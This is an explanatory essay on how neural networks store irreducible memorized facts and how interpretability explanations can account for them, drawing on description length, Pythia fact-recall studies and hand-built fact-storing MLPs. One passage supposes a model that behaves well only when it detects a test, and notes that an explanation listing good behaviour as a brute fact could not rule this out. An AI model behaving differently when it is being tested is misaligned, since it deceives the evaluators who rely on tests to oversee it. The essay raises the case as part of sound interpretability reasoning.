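# Accounting for irreducible memorized information in explanations of neural networks

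## What is irreducible memorized information, and what should an explanation do with it?

Irreducible memorized information is the part of what a neural network has learned that no rule shorter than the information itself can reproduce. The usual example is that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, continues the word "Barack" with "Obama". The two words appear together because a man of that name won the American presidency in 2008 and many people wrote about him. Training left the model with an association between the words that grammar and general knowledge of surnames could not produce.

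A neural network consists of a fixed series of arithmetic operations and a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training produces a file of weights that performs well, but nobody writes down the rules by which the finished network works.

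Explaining a network here means deriving its behaviour from those numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this work, called mechanistic interpretability, to turning machine code back into readable source code. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of networks, judges an explanation by whether it can predict what the network will do. In his August 2026 essay *Returning to ARC*, he imagines generating mathematics problems at random and asking what share of them GPT-5.6 will solve. Anyone can find the share by running the model and counting, but nobody can yet work it out by analysing how the model works.

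A stored fact is an input-output pair that a network gets right and that could not be inferred from the other things it has learned. Stored facts are awkward for this project because a derivation shows that an answer follows from something more general, and a stored fact doesn't. Researchers who study why language models make things up have encountered the same class of facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) separate "arbitrary" facts, whose truth nobody can work out from the training data, from systematic ones such as arithmetic. They prove that a model whose probabilities match real frequencies must invent arbitrary facts at a certain rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of birthdays, where one date is right and 364 are wrong, and knowing a thousand other people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's.

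### Bits and description length

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Four such questions, each halving the possibilities, can identify one of 16 equally likely options, so that choice carries 4 bits. A birthday carries log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. The description length of a thing is the number of bits needed to write it down in an agreed code.

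Regularity makes descriptions shorter. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with three 10,000-bit sequences. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program with a loop prints it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability the shortest program that prints it just contains the whole sequence and an instruction to print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. Grünwald notes that such a sequence can be compressed to a fixed fraction of its length. At exactly four to one, the fraction is 0.72, which leaves about 7,200 bits.

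Irreducible information is what remains in the shortest description of the data after every regularity has been used to shorten it. The repeating sequence has almost none, while the coin tosses have all 10,000 bits. The amount depends slightly on the description language, but the shortest programs in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, however long the data is.

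No computer program can find the shortest description of every sequence. The digits of π look patternless, yet a short program can print any number of them. So failing to find a rule behind some data is weak evidence that no rule exists. Calling a particular fact in a real network irreducible is therefore a working judgement that a better analysis might overturn.

### A table of 1,024 athletes

We can build a toy case that avoids that doubt. A small network learns only to output an athlete's club when given the athlete's name. There are 1,024 athletes, and each one's club was drawn at random from 16 equally likely clubs. After training, the network gets all 1,024 right. Each answer carries 4 bits, so together the answers hold 1,024 × 4 = 4,096 bits.

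This is a pure memorization task, meaning that seen examples help predict unseen ones only by showing how often each answer occurs. The definition comes from a series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team on how language models recall facts. In their basketball example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does little to help someone name Donovan Mitchell's team. Real leagues fit the definition less well, since a name can hint at a country and a country at a sport, but the random draw removes such hints.

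For almost every table, even a clever code could not give a shorter description, which can be proved by counting. There are 16^1,024 = 2^4,096 possible tables. There is one description of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on up to 2^4,095 of length 4,095. That makes 2^4,096 − 1 descriptions shorter than 4,096 bits, one fewer than the number of tables. Two tables cannot share a description, so at least one table has no shorter description. *Average-Case Complexity of Shellsort*, a paper on sorting algorithms, gives this argument for strings of any length.

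The same count shows that large savings are rare. To save more than 10 bits, a description must have 4,085 bits or fewer. There are only 2^4,086 − 1 such descriptions, so fewer than one table in 1,024 can be shortened that much. Fewer than one table in 10^30 can be shortened by more than 100 bits, about 2.4 per cent of its length. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* concludes that strings with no shorter description are patternless, because anyone who found a pattern could use it to write a shorter description.

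Giving the table a one-bit name by choosing the code after seeing it doesn't avoid the 4,096 bits, because the reader then needs a code book that contains them. Even real regularities sometimes save little. Suppose the league required every club to have exactly 64 athletes. This rule would reduce the number of possible tables and save about 63 bits, minus the bits needed to state it. About 4,033 bits would remain, and they would still be irreducible.

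Running the network on all 1,024 names reproduces the table, so the recipe and the weights together are a description of the table. For all but a tiny fraction of tables, that description must take up very nearly 4,096 bits or more, no matter how the network is built or how long it trained. The same limit applies to any explanation from which a reader could work out all 1,024 answers, because that explanation would also be a description of the table.

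### Three things one might want explained

People who ask for an explanation of a stored fact may be asking for quite different things.

Readers may want to know why a memorized fact is true. For "Barack" and "Obama", the answer lies in American electoral history, not in the weights. A more modest question is why the network learned the fact, and the answer to that is in the training data. Google DeepMind's team suggests looking for it with influence functions, which trace a model's output back to the training examples behind it. For the athletes, neither answer explains much. The fact is true because of a random draw, and the network learned it because the draw was in the training data.

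They may instead want to know how the weights store the fact. This question has a partial answer for word pairs. A transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors, uses one matrix (the embedding) to turn each token into a list of numbers and another (the unembedding) to turn the final list into scores for the next token. The product of the two matrices is a grid with a score for every pair of tokens. A model with no layers between them has only this grid, so the best it can do is approximate how often each token follows each other token. Elhage and colleagues observe that the same product appears as one term in the equations of every larger transformer, where it often seems to cover pairs that general grammatical rules miss, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

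Their analysis concerns very small models without multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which larger models put between the steps that move information from word to word. *Bigram Subnetworks* looked for the weights behind such word-pair predictions in language models that have MLPs, and found that fewer than 0.2 per cent of the parameters suffice, most of them in the first MLP layer. This narrows down where the associations are stored but doesn't explain how they work. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) build layers that store chosen facts directly, but they still describe the mechanisms that trained models use for facts in general as unclear. Google DeepMind's team goes further and argues that a pure memorization task has no meaningful intermediate steps to find, only features specific to single examples.

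Or they may want to know what storing the fact implies for the network's behaviour. Suppose the toy network is given two names and looks up both clubs, and a second stage then answers "yes" if the clubs match and "no" if they differ. To show that the network is right on every pair of athletes, someone could run all 523,776 pairs. Or they could check the 1,024 lookups against the table and the second stage on the 256 possible combinations of two clubs. If the second stage receives only the two clubs, these 1,280 checks settle every answer.

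That argument doesn't depend on why an athlete belongs to her club or which weights store that fact. The derivation takes the table as given. The entries that an explanation includes without deriving them make up its residual table. This last sort of explanation is enough to support a claim about behaviour, even if the electoral history and how the weights store the table are unknown, but only for inputs that the table covers. A misspelled name has no row, so a claim about misspelled names would need a separate argument about what the network does with them.

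### Guarantees and estimates

People use "certify" and "verify" for two kinds of claim about behaviour. The stronger is a guarantee, which is a proved bound, and the weaker is an estimate, which is a best guess that could change if more structure were found.

The pair questions show how much an estimate can differ from a guarantee. Suppose someone has established that the second stage works and that the network stores one club for each athlete, but has not read the table, and wants to know how many of the 523,776 pairs will get the answer "yes". If the clubs show no pattern, two athletes share one with probability 1/16, so the estimate is 32,736. For a table drawn at random, the standard deviation is about 175, so the true count will rarely be more than a few hundred away. A guarantee has to hold for every table the network might store. The count is lowest when the clubs are all the same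 size, at 32,256, and highest when every athlete is in the same club, at 523,776. Without the table, one can prove only that the count lies in this range.

The estimate is far more informative than the guarantee, but it can be badly wrong. If whoever prepared the data had put everyone in the same club, the estimate would be off by a factor of sixteen, but the guarantee would still hold. Reading the table gives a result that is both informative and guaranteed, but the explanation must then include the table's 4,096 bits.

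ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* makes the same contrast for networks in general. A proof must allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and must assume the worst about each. ARC considers this unworkable for large networks and proposes to assume no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. The example is again π. If we treat its digits as random, our best guess is that a tenth of them are 0, which few people doubt although nobody has proved it. ARC also writes of using such arguments to "heuristically verify" properties of a network, but this is the loose usage of "verify", since the result is an estimate.

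ARC wants to derive this kind of estimate by analyzing the network's structure. A test score instead comes from running the network on a sample of inputs and assuming that the rest are similar. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a case where structural analysis works. Its method estimates a network's average output without running the network, and for wide networks it is more accurate than sampling. But these networks have random weights, so they have memorized no facts, and the result leaves open how well the method would work on networks that have memorized many.

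### Deriving everything and exempting anything

No explanation can derive every fact. The counting argument rules it out for the athletes, and for "Obama" it would require including the history of the United States. So some facts have to go into the residual table without being derived.

An analyst can always construct a residual table. Google DeepMind's team points out that, for any finite set of inputs, each neuron can be read as a lookup table over those inputs, and the network's output as a sum of such tables. This holds whether the network has learned a general rule or memorized. An analyst who may exempt any fact from explanation can therefore exempt all of them, and correctly list what the network does without explaining it.

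Worse, people can put the behaviour they most want explained into the table along with the surnames. "The model behaves well whenever the prompt asks it to" may be true of every test so far. If it is entered as one more brute fact, nobody has to derive it. But it is equally consistent with a model that behaves well in general and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, so the explanation would not support any claim about what the model does when nobody is testing it, which is the case that matters.

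Description length at least gives a way to penalize an explanation for treating information as irreducible. Listing the answers to all the pair questions takes 523,776 yes-or-no entries, while the club table and a one-line rule give the same answers from little more than 4,096 bits, so treating the pair answers as brute facts makes the description much longer than it needs to be. Whether such a penalty also prevents an explanation from listing good behaviour as a brute fact is in dispute. The statement that a network behaves well is short in English, but it might be very long if "behaves well" had to be defined in terms of inputs and outputs.

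## Can a stored fact be explained by the parts of the network that store it?

An explanation that lists a stored fact in its residual table does not show how the network produces it. A better explanation would show how the network's parts turn a name into the right answer. Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for one in an ordinary language model and published the results in December 2023 in its series on factual recall, *Fact Finding*. The team located the layers that look facts up but could not work out how those layers do it.

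### Looking up an athlete's sport

The team studied Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights. They gave it prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. To find the parts that mattered, they used ablation, which means replacing a part's output, for example with its average over many inputs, and checking whether the model still answers correctly.

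Most of the model proved unnecessary for finding the sport of an athlete whose name has two tokens. Early attention layers bring the first name to the surname's position and add the two. Five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, then process the sum. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a curve that suppresses negative values. After the fifth layer, a linear formula can extract the sport. This reduced model was right for 86 per cent of a filtered set of names, compared with about a third for guessing.

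The MLP layers have to respond to the first name and surname together, not just add up evidence from each. Suppose a network scored names for basketball by adding one number for the first name and one for the surname. The scores for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would then add up to the same total as the scores for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so the network could not give high scores to both real players and low scores to both of the others.

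The simplest hypothesis was that single neurons do this. A neuron that adds 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0 will output 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith. Each neuron would have to respond to many athletes and would sometimes respond to the wrong pair, but many neurons would respond to each athlete, so the errors would mostly cancel. The team called this hypothesis single-step detokenization.

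Two results count against this account. Cutting the connections between the five layers significantly reduced performance, especially when the team cut connections from the first of the five, but it should have done no harm if the layers operated side by side. The team also checked nine facts about Michael Jordan and found very low correlations between the neurons that mattered for each, except for two facts that were both years. Under this account, the same neurons should matter for everything the model knows about a person.

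A further test measured where the combining happens. It took a neuron's activity for Michael Jordan, subtracted its average for other Michaels and its average for other Jordans, and added back its average for names with neither. The resulting excess is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for a neuron that merely adds evidence, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for one that responds only to the pair. The neurons that directly feed the final readout accounted for only about 23 per cent of this excess in the median case, so much of the combining must happen in earlier neurons. The team made many subjective choices in designing this test and doesn't rely on it heavily, but the other results are evidence against the simple idea even without it.

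Under their other hypothesis, hash and lookup, early layers scramble each name into a code that has almost nothing in common with any other name's code, and later layers match codes to sports. In the strict version, nobody could predict the sport from the early codes. But when the team trained simple classifiers on the model's state after each layer, accuracy on names held out of training started at 50 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and rose fairly smoothly. The early layers also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, which pure scrambling would not do.

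The layers do scramble the names to some extent. They went 60 to 70 per cent of the way to destroying the names' additive structure, compared with 20 to 40 per cent for layers whose weights the team had shuffled. These results fit a looser version of the hypothesis, in which the layers scramble names and build up information about the sport at the same time. But the team found this version extremely hard to falsify, so the results don't support it very strongly.

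One neuron did have a recognisable role. It is more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen athlete from another sport about 89 per cent of the time. Replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players, a measure of prediction error, from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its role is to amplify evidence for baseball that earlier neurons have assembled. It also responds to the word "External" in "External Links", so the label "baseball neuron" is accurate only when the inputs are athletes.

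The team says it "mostly failed" at its ambitious goal of explaining how the weights of these layers turn names into sports. It did establish where the lookup happens and what form the answer takes, and it recommended treating the layers as a black box and studying how later layers use the answers. The team acknowledges that its evidence for pessimism is weakened by the fact that, with 1,500 facts and 50,000 neurons, very many mechanisms would fit the data. However, it also trained small networks on pairs of integers with random labels, where it could generate as much data as it liked, and found them no easier to interpret.

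### Microfeatures and macrofeatures

In a later post of the series, Google DeepMind's team argues that it should have expected this. The argument relies on distinguishing microfeatures from macrofeatures. A microfeature picks out one input, or a small cluster of closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature describes something many inputs share, such as "first name is George".

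In the earlier example, 1,024 athletes were assigned clubs at random. If some macrofeature of the names helped to determine the club, anyone who knew about it could guess the clubs of new athletes better than base rates allow, and the task would not be pure memorization. So a pure memorization task has no relevant macrofeatures. A network may still carry irrelevant ones. Pythia, for example, preserves some first names through to its output, but these don't explain why it gives one sport rather than another.

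A neuron's lookup table is a weighted sum of microfeatures. If a neuron outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, its table is 3 × "is LeBron James" + 1 × "is Aaron Judge", and so on through the list. A neuron in an image classifier often has a better description. For example, a neuron with high values for every picture that has a vertical edge on the left is an edge detector. Pure memorization has no better description, because that description would have to be a relevant macrofeature and there are none.

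So none of the neurons' tables means anything by itself. Training has found tables whose sum happens to be highest for the right answer in every row. The team concludes that the only complete interpretation left is the whole network's table of inputs and outputs. For the athletes, this is the same residual table an analyst could have written down without looking at any weights.

The argument has to exclude features that the network computes from the answer. Many athletes share the feature "plays basketball", and it is obviously relevant, but the team counts it as available only after the lookup. This restriction is fair if the lookup has a clear end. In Pythia, however, the sport becomes gradually easier to read from layer to layer, so some intermediate states can be interpreted as partial answers. They still don't show where the first evidence for the answer came from.

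### Meaningless steps in a method we understand

Even if we accept the argument, we could still fully understand how a network stores facts. Suppose we build a two-stage network that stores the clubs of the 1,024 athletes. The first stage maps each name to a randomly chosen 10-bit row number, and the second outputs the club in that row. "The third bit of the row number is 1" is true of about half the athletes and is useless for predicting their clubs. All the intermediate states are meaningless in Google DeepMind's sense, yet we know exactly how the network works. We could say what each weight is for and how many more athletes would fit.

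Google DeepMind's team accepts this possibility and suggests that a memorizing network might resemble bagging, in which many weak classifiers vote. If 1,000 neurons each favoured the right one of two answers for 55 per cent of athletes, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. We could understand why the vote works without interpreting any single neuron.

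The team has two doubts about looking for such schemes. The first is that whenever it falsified a concrete hypothesis, several similar ones remained, often harder to test. The second is whether knowing the scheme would be useful without meaningful intermediate states. This second doubt seems too strong. The table gives the network's answers for the listed names, but someone who knows how the storage works may also be able to derive how the network responds to an input slightly different from a listed one. Networks that people have built to store facts are an example.

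### Rules of thumb with exceptions

Few real tasks are pure memorization. English plurals mostly follow the rule "add s", but "child" becomes "children", and a model that gets every plural right has to store the exceptions. Google DeepMind's team calls this memorization with rules of thumb. Examples the model has seen help somewhat with new ones, but perfect performance still requires some lookup. An analyst can reasonably search the model for the features the rule depends on and expect to find only lookup behind "children". A rule with a list of exceptions also takes fewer bits to write down than a full list of plurals.

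The exceptions differ from random noise because they are fixed. If the plural of "child" varied from one occasion to the next, the best possible model could only give each form its correct probability. But the plural is always the same, and a model that had learned only how often nouns break the rule would still get it wrong.

One fact can also help to predict another. In the team's example, each point has a random-looking colour and a random-looking shape, but blue points are nearly always circles. Similarly, suppose our toy network had to give both an athlete's club and the club's home city. It could store a club for each of the 1,024 athletes and a city for each of the 16 clubs, instead of a separate city for each athlete. The club would then be a meaningful step between name and city, although the step from name to club would be as opaque as before.

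The sports task mixed memorized facts with rules of thumb. The last token of an athlete's name alone predicts the sport better than an uninformed guess, and the model may also use the cultural origin of names. Some of the information that the classifiers found in early layers could come from these rules, which complicates the evidence against hash and lookup. The strict hypothesis might fit better for athletes whose names give no clue to their sport.

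### Networks built to store facts

Another way to learn about storage is to build a network that does it. Stanford's Hazy Research group took this route in late 2025. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) say that an MLP stores a set of facts if, for every input, its output matches the correct answer's vector better than any other answer's vector. (The measure of matching is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers place by place and adds up the results. Language models use it to score possible next tokens.)

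By the same counting argument as for the clubs, a table with F inputs and F possible answers takes F log₂ F bits, or 10,240 bits for 1,024 facts. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must therefore grow at least in proportion to F log F.

The group's method is easiest to follow in a special case from *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, in which Dugan, Garcia and colleagues represent each input by a list of numbers with a 1 in one place, a −1 in another and 0 everywhere else. Lists of length 33 allow 33 × 32 = 1,056 such inputs, enough for our athletes. Suppose an athlete's list has the 1 in place 5 and the −1 in place 9. One part of the layer, the gate, sets negative numbers to zero, which leaves only the 1 in place 5. Another part multiplies the original list by a grid of weights. The grid's diagonal entries are all 0, and its entry in row 5,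 column 9 is minus the athlete's club number. Row 5 therefore gives 0 − (−club) = club, and the gate's zeros block the other rows. Each athlete's club is stored in a single weight, which we can locate from the positions of the 1 and the −1 in the athlete's list.

Inputs inside a language model are less orderly, so the group sets the gates at random, which makes the output depend linearly on the remaining weights. Finding those weights then means solving a system of linear equations, one per fact. In general, each weight in the solution depends on many facts, so there is no longer a separate weight for each athlete, although the method of storage is still clear.

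This gives one output number per input, but a layer in a language model has to output a vector, which may have thousands of numbers. Building a separate copy for each number would take far too many weights. The group avoids this by having the layer compute a short code, whose length grows only with log F, and expanding the code with a random matrix. The expansion introduces small errors, but the layer still recalls the fact correctly as long as the right answer remains the best match. When the answer vectors are well spread out, the total number of weights grows in proportion to F log F, in line with the lower limit. But each weight may need up to about log F bits, so the total number of bits can exceed the optimum by a factor of log F.

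In tests, the construction by Dugan and colleagues needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than an earlier one, and the number of weights grew with the number of facts at the same rate as in trained MLPs. This doesn't show that trained MLPs use the same method, since different methods can have the same growth rate. Dugan and colleagues also define a measure of how easily dot products can distinguish the answer vectors, which predicts the size of MLP needed for both built and trained networks with an R² above 0.97. So the arrangement of the answer vectors appears to limit storage whatever the mechanism.

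### Similarity-weighted lookup

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) gives a simpler construction. It starts from an old idea, the Hebbian memory, which compares a query with every stored input and adds up the stored answers, weighted by similarity. Suppose the query is an athlete at club A, with similarity 1 to her own stored entry and 0.6 to two athletes at club B. Club A gets 1 and club B gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the memory gives the wrong answer. If we square the similarities, club A still gets 1 but club B gets 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, so the answer is right. The paper's MLP approximates this squaring by multiplying pairs of random combinations of the input, and it needs no training.

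They also prove that any MLP of the usual form is exactly such a memory over its stored examples, given a suitable measure of similarity and sufficiently varied examples. The "answers" in the theorem are whatever the MLP outputs, and the proof also holds for a network that has learned a general rule. This description, like the reading of neurons as lookup tables, can always be applied, so it can't be used to determine whether a trained network arrived at its answers by memorizing.

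Unlike the table alone, the analysis of built networks covers inputs that have no row in the table, though only those close to inputs that do. Attention layers pass on slightly distorted versions of the stored inputs, so an MLP inside a transformer needs some margin between the right answer and the alternatives. In a companion post, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), Garcia, Liu and colleagues derive a limit on the distortion that their construction tolerates, roughly √(d/(F log F)) for F facts and vectors of length d. Storing more facts in vectors of the same length lowers this limit.

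Researchers can also replace all the stored facts at once. When Dugan and colleagues replaced the MLP of a one-layer transformer with an MLP that stored different facts, the transformer gave the new answers without retraining, and its loss on unrelated tokens changed by less than 3 per cent. But they had first altered the transformer so that it would rely on the MLP, for example by removing the connections that let information bypass it. Ordinary language models have those connections, and may store facts in ways that make such a clean swap impossible.

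Garcia and colleagues describe their work as "constructive, rather than mechanistic" interpretability. Their basic construction needs 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained MLP to store the same facts. They list as an open question how pretrained language models store facts.

### Writing the weights by hand

The gap in storage between hand-built and trained networks gives a rough measure of what researchers still don't understand. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes a small network that learned about 2 bits per weight when trained on a random table of bits. The best construction its author found stored 1.58 bits per weight, so the author concludes that the trained network's exact workings remain unexplained.

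A 2026 challenge on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment, turned this kind of comparison into a contest. Entrants must produce the weights of a small MLP that stores random facts, each of which assigns a label to a pair of input tokens. They can't use gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used in training) or any other general-purpose search. They may solve equations, since the procedure is meant to embody an explanation of how the facts are stored.

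The organisers' own entry assigns each label a set of neurons, and the sets can overlap. It chooses the input weights so that a label's neurons all output 0 whenever that label is correct, and it gives those neurons negative weights towards the label. Suppose label A has neurons 1, 2 and 3, and label B has neurons 3, 4 and 5. For an input whose label is A, neurons 1, 2 and 3 output 0, so A scores 0. If neurons 4 and 5 output 2 and 1, and their weights towards B are both −1, B scores −3 and A wins. The method fails only when all the neurons of some wrong label also output 0.

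When the organisers required 90 per cent accuracy, this entry stored about a tenth as many facts as trained networks, and the number grew with network size at nearly the same rate. When they required perfect accuracy, it fell further behind as the networks grew. Training the output weights while keeping the handwritten input weights narrowed the gap at 90 per cent accuracy to a factor of about 3.5. The organisers also compared the weights and found that trained networks seem to mark a label with patterns of active neurons, while the handwritten ones use inactive neurons, so the entry does not describe what training produces.

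A much more efficient solution exists if the network has one more neuron than there are input tokens. The first token switches off every neuron but its own, the second token writes the label's number into that neuron, and the extra neuron helps read it out. This stores every possible pair perfectly. A reader suggested extending it to smaller networks by ignoring some tokens, but then the network loses every fact that depends on them. The organisers doubt that training would find anything like this solution or the Stanford construction, which beat their own entry in preliminary tests but still fell well short of trained networks.

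One of them has since reported that AI agents found handwritten solutions that store about as many facts as trained networks, and sometimes slightly more. These results are unpublished, and the organiser was still checking them. If they hold up, matching a trained network's capacity will no longer be enough to show that someone has explained the network, because several unrelated methods could match it. The organiser has already set the agents the harder task of finding solutions whose weights and neuron activity also look like those of trained networks.

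## How can a model be divided into an algorithm and a residual table?

An explanation can separate the answers that follow from a rule from those that have to be listed, even when nobody can say how the network's parts store a fact. For English plurals, the rule is "add s" and the list includes "children". The boundary is often less obvious, because an analyst can always add another clause to the rule or another row to the list. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one whose rule and list take the fewest bits in total.

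### Describing behaviour in two parts

A two-part code is a description made of a rule followed by whatever the rule gets wrong or leaves open. For a network's behaviour, its length is

L(rule) + L(behaviour given the rule),

where L is the number of bits in an agreed code. The rule may give definite answers or only probabilities. If it gives the network's actual answer a probability of 1/4, the second part needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits to record that answer. ARC's surprise accounting adds up two similar terms, the length of an explanation and the surprise that the explanation leaves.

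*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restates the principle in its usual form, where the thing described is a set of data and the rule is a model of those data. Here the thing described is the network's own list of inputs and outputs, which can differ from the data. Suppose a typing error in the training data puts one athlete at the wrong club, and the network never learns the error. A description of the data must include the error, but a description of the network's behaviour must leave it out. If the network gives the wrong club for another athlete whose club is correct in the data, the description of its behaviour must explain or list that wrong answer.

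Repetition also affects whether a fact belongs in the model or the residual. Suppose the training text mentions each of the 1,024 athletes ten times, always with her club. Encoding the club each time takes 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 bits. Storing the club table in the model takes only 4,096 bits and lets the model predict the club at every mention. The shortest two-part description of the text therefore includes the whole table in its model, alongside the grammar. In the list of the network's behaviour, each athlete appears only once, so moving her entry into the rule saves nothing. The same principle can therefore count stored facts as part of the model when applied to training data but as residual when applied to behaviour.

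### A rule with 64 exceptions

When the clubs were drawn at random, no rule could shorten the athletes' table. Suppose instead that a rule about names gives the network's answer for 960 of the 1,024 athletes. The residual table then has to identify the 64 exceptions and give their clubs.

There are C(1024, 64) ways to choose 64 names from 1,024, which is about 2^341, so identifying the exceptions takes about 341 bits. The rule's answer is wrong for each of them, which leaves 15 possible clubs, and 64 × log₂ 15 is about 250 bits. Together that makes about 591 bits, compared with 4,096 for the plain table. (About ten more bits would record that there are 64 exceptions; the figures here leave them out.)

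The rule therefore shortens the description only if someone can state it in fewer than about 3,505 bits. With a 500-bit rule, the whole description takes 1,091 bits. With a 3,600-bit rule, the whole description is longer than the plain table, even though the rule is right for 94 per cent of the athletes.

Each exception costs about 9.2 bits, more than twice as much as a row of the plain table, because the description has to say whose row it is. The balance shifts as exceptions become more common:

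| Exceptions | Bits to identify them | Bits for their clubs | Total | Longest rule that still pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 341 | 250 | 591 | 3,505 |
| 128 | 552 | 500 | 1,052 | 3,044 |
| 256 | 826 | 1,000 | 1,826 | 2,270 |
| 512 | 1,019 | 2,000 | 3,019 | 1,077 |
| 768 | 826 | 3,000 | 3,826 | 270 |
| 960 | 341 | 3,751 | 4,092 | 4 |

A rule can be wrong more often than right and still shorten the total description. A 500-bit rule does so until there are about 680 exceptions. With more exceptions, the shortest description omits the rule and puts all 4,096 bits in the residual table. A rule with 960 exceptions does no better than guessing, and it saves only 4 bits in the table, fewer than are needed to state the number of exceptions.

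The same comparison applies to each addition to a rule. Suppose one more clause would give the right club for 16 of the 64 exceptions. Listing the remaining 48 would take about 463 bits, which is 128 fewer than listing all 64, so the clause is worth adding if it takes fewer than 128 bits. *Meaningful Information* makes the general point that the shortest two-part code moves a regularity into the rule only if this shortens the rest of the description by more than it lengthens the rule.

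But the total length does not determine how to divide the description between the rule and the table. An analyst could move the 64 exceptions into the rule, which would then take 1,091 bits and leave the table empty. Describing the randomly drawn clubs takes 4,096 bits whether the analyst puts all of them in a "rule" or in the table. Choosing between descriptions of equal length requires another principle.

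### Where structure ends

Andrei Kolmogorov's answer was the structure function, which Vereshchagin and Vitányi analyse in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* (2004). For the athletes, given a budget of *a* bits, we take the smallest set of tables that contains the network's actual table and can be described in at most *a* bits. The function's value is the base-2 logarithm of the number of tables in that set, which is the number of bits still needed to pick out the right table.

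When almost no bits are allowed for describing a set, the best available set contains all possible tables, and the function equals 4,096. An analyst can use more bits to specify individual entries, but each bit lowers the function by only one, so the bits used and the bits remaining still total 4,096. At 500 bits, the analyst can state the rule and describe the set of all tables that break it for exactly 64 names. There are about 2^591 such tables, so the function drops abruptly from about 3,596 to 591. Any further bits can only specify exceptions, and each again lowers the function by one, until it reaches zero at 1,091 bits.

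The sum of budget and remainder is 4,096 before the drop and 1,091 after it. Structure ends at 500 bits, where the sum first reaches its minimum. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes the same choice more generally, defining the meaningful information as the simplest model whose two-part description is no longer than the shortest description of any kind. For the athletes, this separates the rule from the 64 exceptions, provided that the rule cannot be stated more briefly and the exceptions have no pattern.

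Sophistication is the size of the structural part at that point. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) defines it roughly as the smallest amount of non-random information in a two-part program that is close to the shortest possible. Sophistication is about 500 bits for the league with the rule and near zero for the league with random clubs, although the random league's table takes far more bits to describe. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) likewise notes that the structural part of a random string's description is empty.

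Some of the vocabulary in this literature fits stored facts badly. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of a record of observations under gravity, in which the laws of gravity and the settings of the experiment are "meaningful" information and the measurement errors are "accidental". By this definition, if a rule predicts athletes' clubs, the club of an athlete who is an exception to it is also accidental. But her club is fixed, unlike a measurement error, and someone who asks the network about her needs her row in the residual table, not the rule.

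### Irreducible to whom?

No program can find the shortest description of every table, so there is no general way to confirm that a division is the best one. Decoding a 1,091-bit description and comparing the result with the network's answers shows whether the description is correct. But the 64 exceptions may follow an unnoticed pattern, in which case part of the residual table should be in the rule.

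No one can prove that a particular network has a great deal of structure. Finzi and colleagues draw this from a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. Any given formal system has a limit such that no proof can show that a specific string's complexity exceeds it, even though nearly all long strings do exceed it. The same limit, up to a constant, applies to proofs of high sophistication, although highly sophisticated strings do exist. Finzi and colleagues put the usual limit at no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models hold terabytes.

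The choice of code also affects the division. The constant difference in description length between languages hardly matters for very long data, but for 1,024 athletes it can determine which description is shortest. If one language has the rule as a built-in function, stating it might take 20 bits, and the best description is the rule with its 64 exceptions. If stating the rule takes 3,600 bits in another language, the best description there is the plain table.

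The number of inputs matters for the same reason. Suppose the league had 10,240 athletes and the rule failed for 640 of them, the same proportion as before. The exceptions would take about 5,950 bits and the plain table 40,960, so even the 3,600-bit rule would save more than 31,000 bits. Whether an athlete's club counts as an instance of a rule or as a brute fact therefore depends partly on how many other athletes the analyst includes.

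A harder problem arises when a short rule exists but nobody could find it. Suppose a league has 2^20 athletes, about a million. Someone numbers them, encrypts each number with a secret 128-bit key and uses four bits of the result to choose that athlete's club. A plain table of the clubs takes about 4.2 million bits, while the encryption program and key might take a few thousand. Yet if the cipher is good, no feasible analysis of the clubs would reveal any pattern, so an analyst would put all 4.2 million bits into the residual table. Programmers use the same method to generate random-looking numbers. Finzi and colleagues give the example of JAX, a machine learning library, which encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key.

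Finzi and colleagues respond by making the division depend on how much computation the observer can do. They consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

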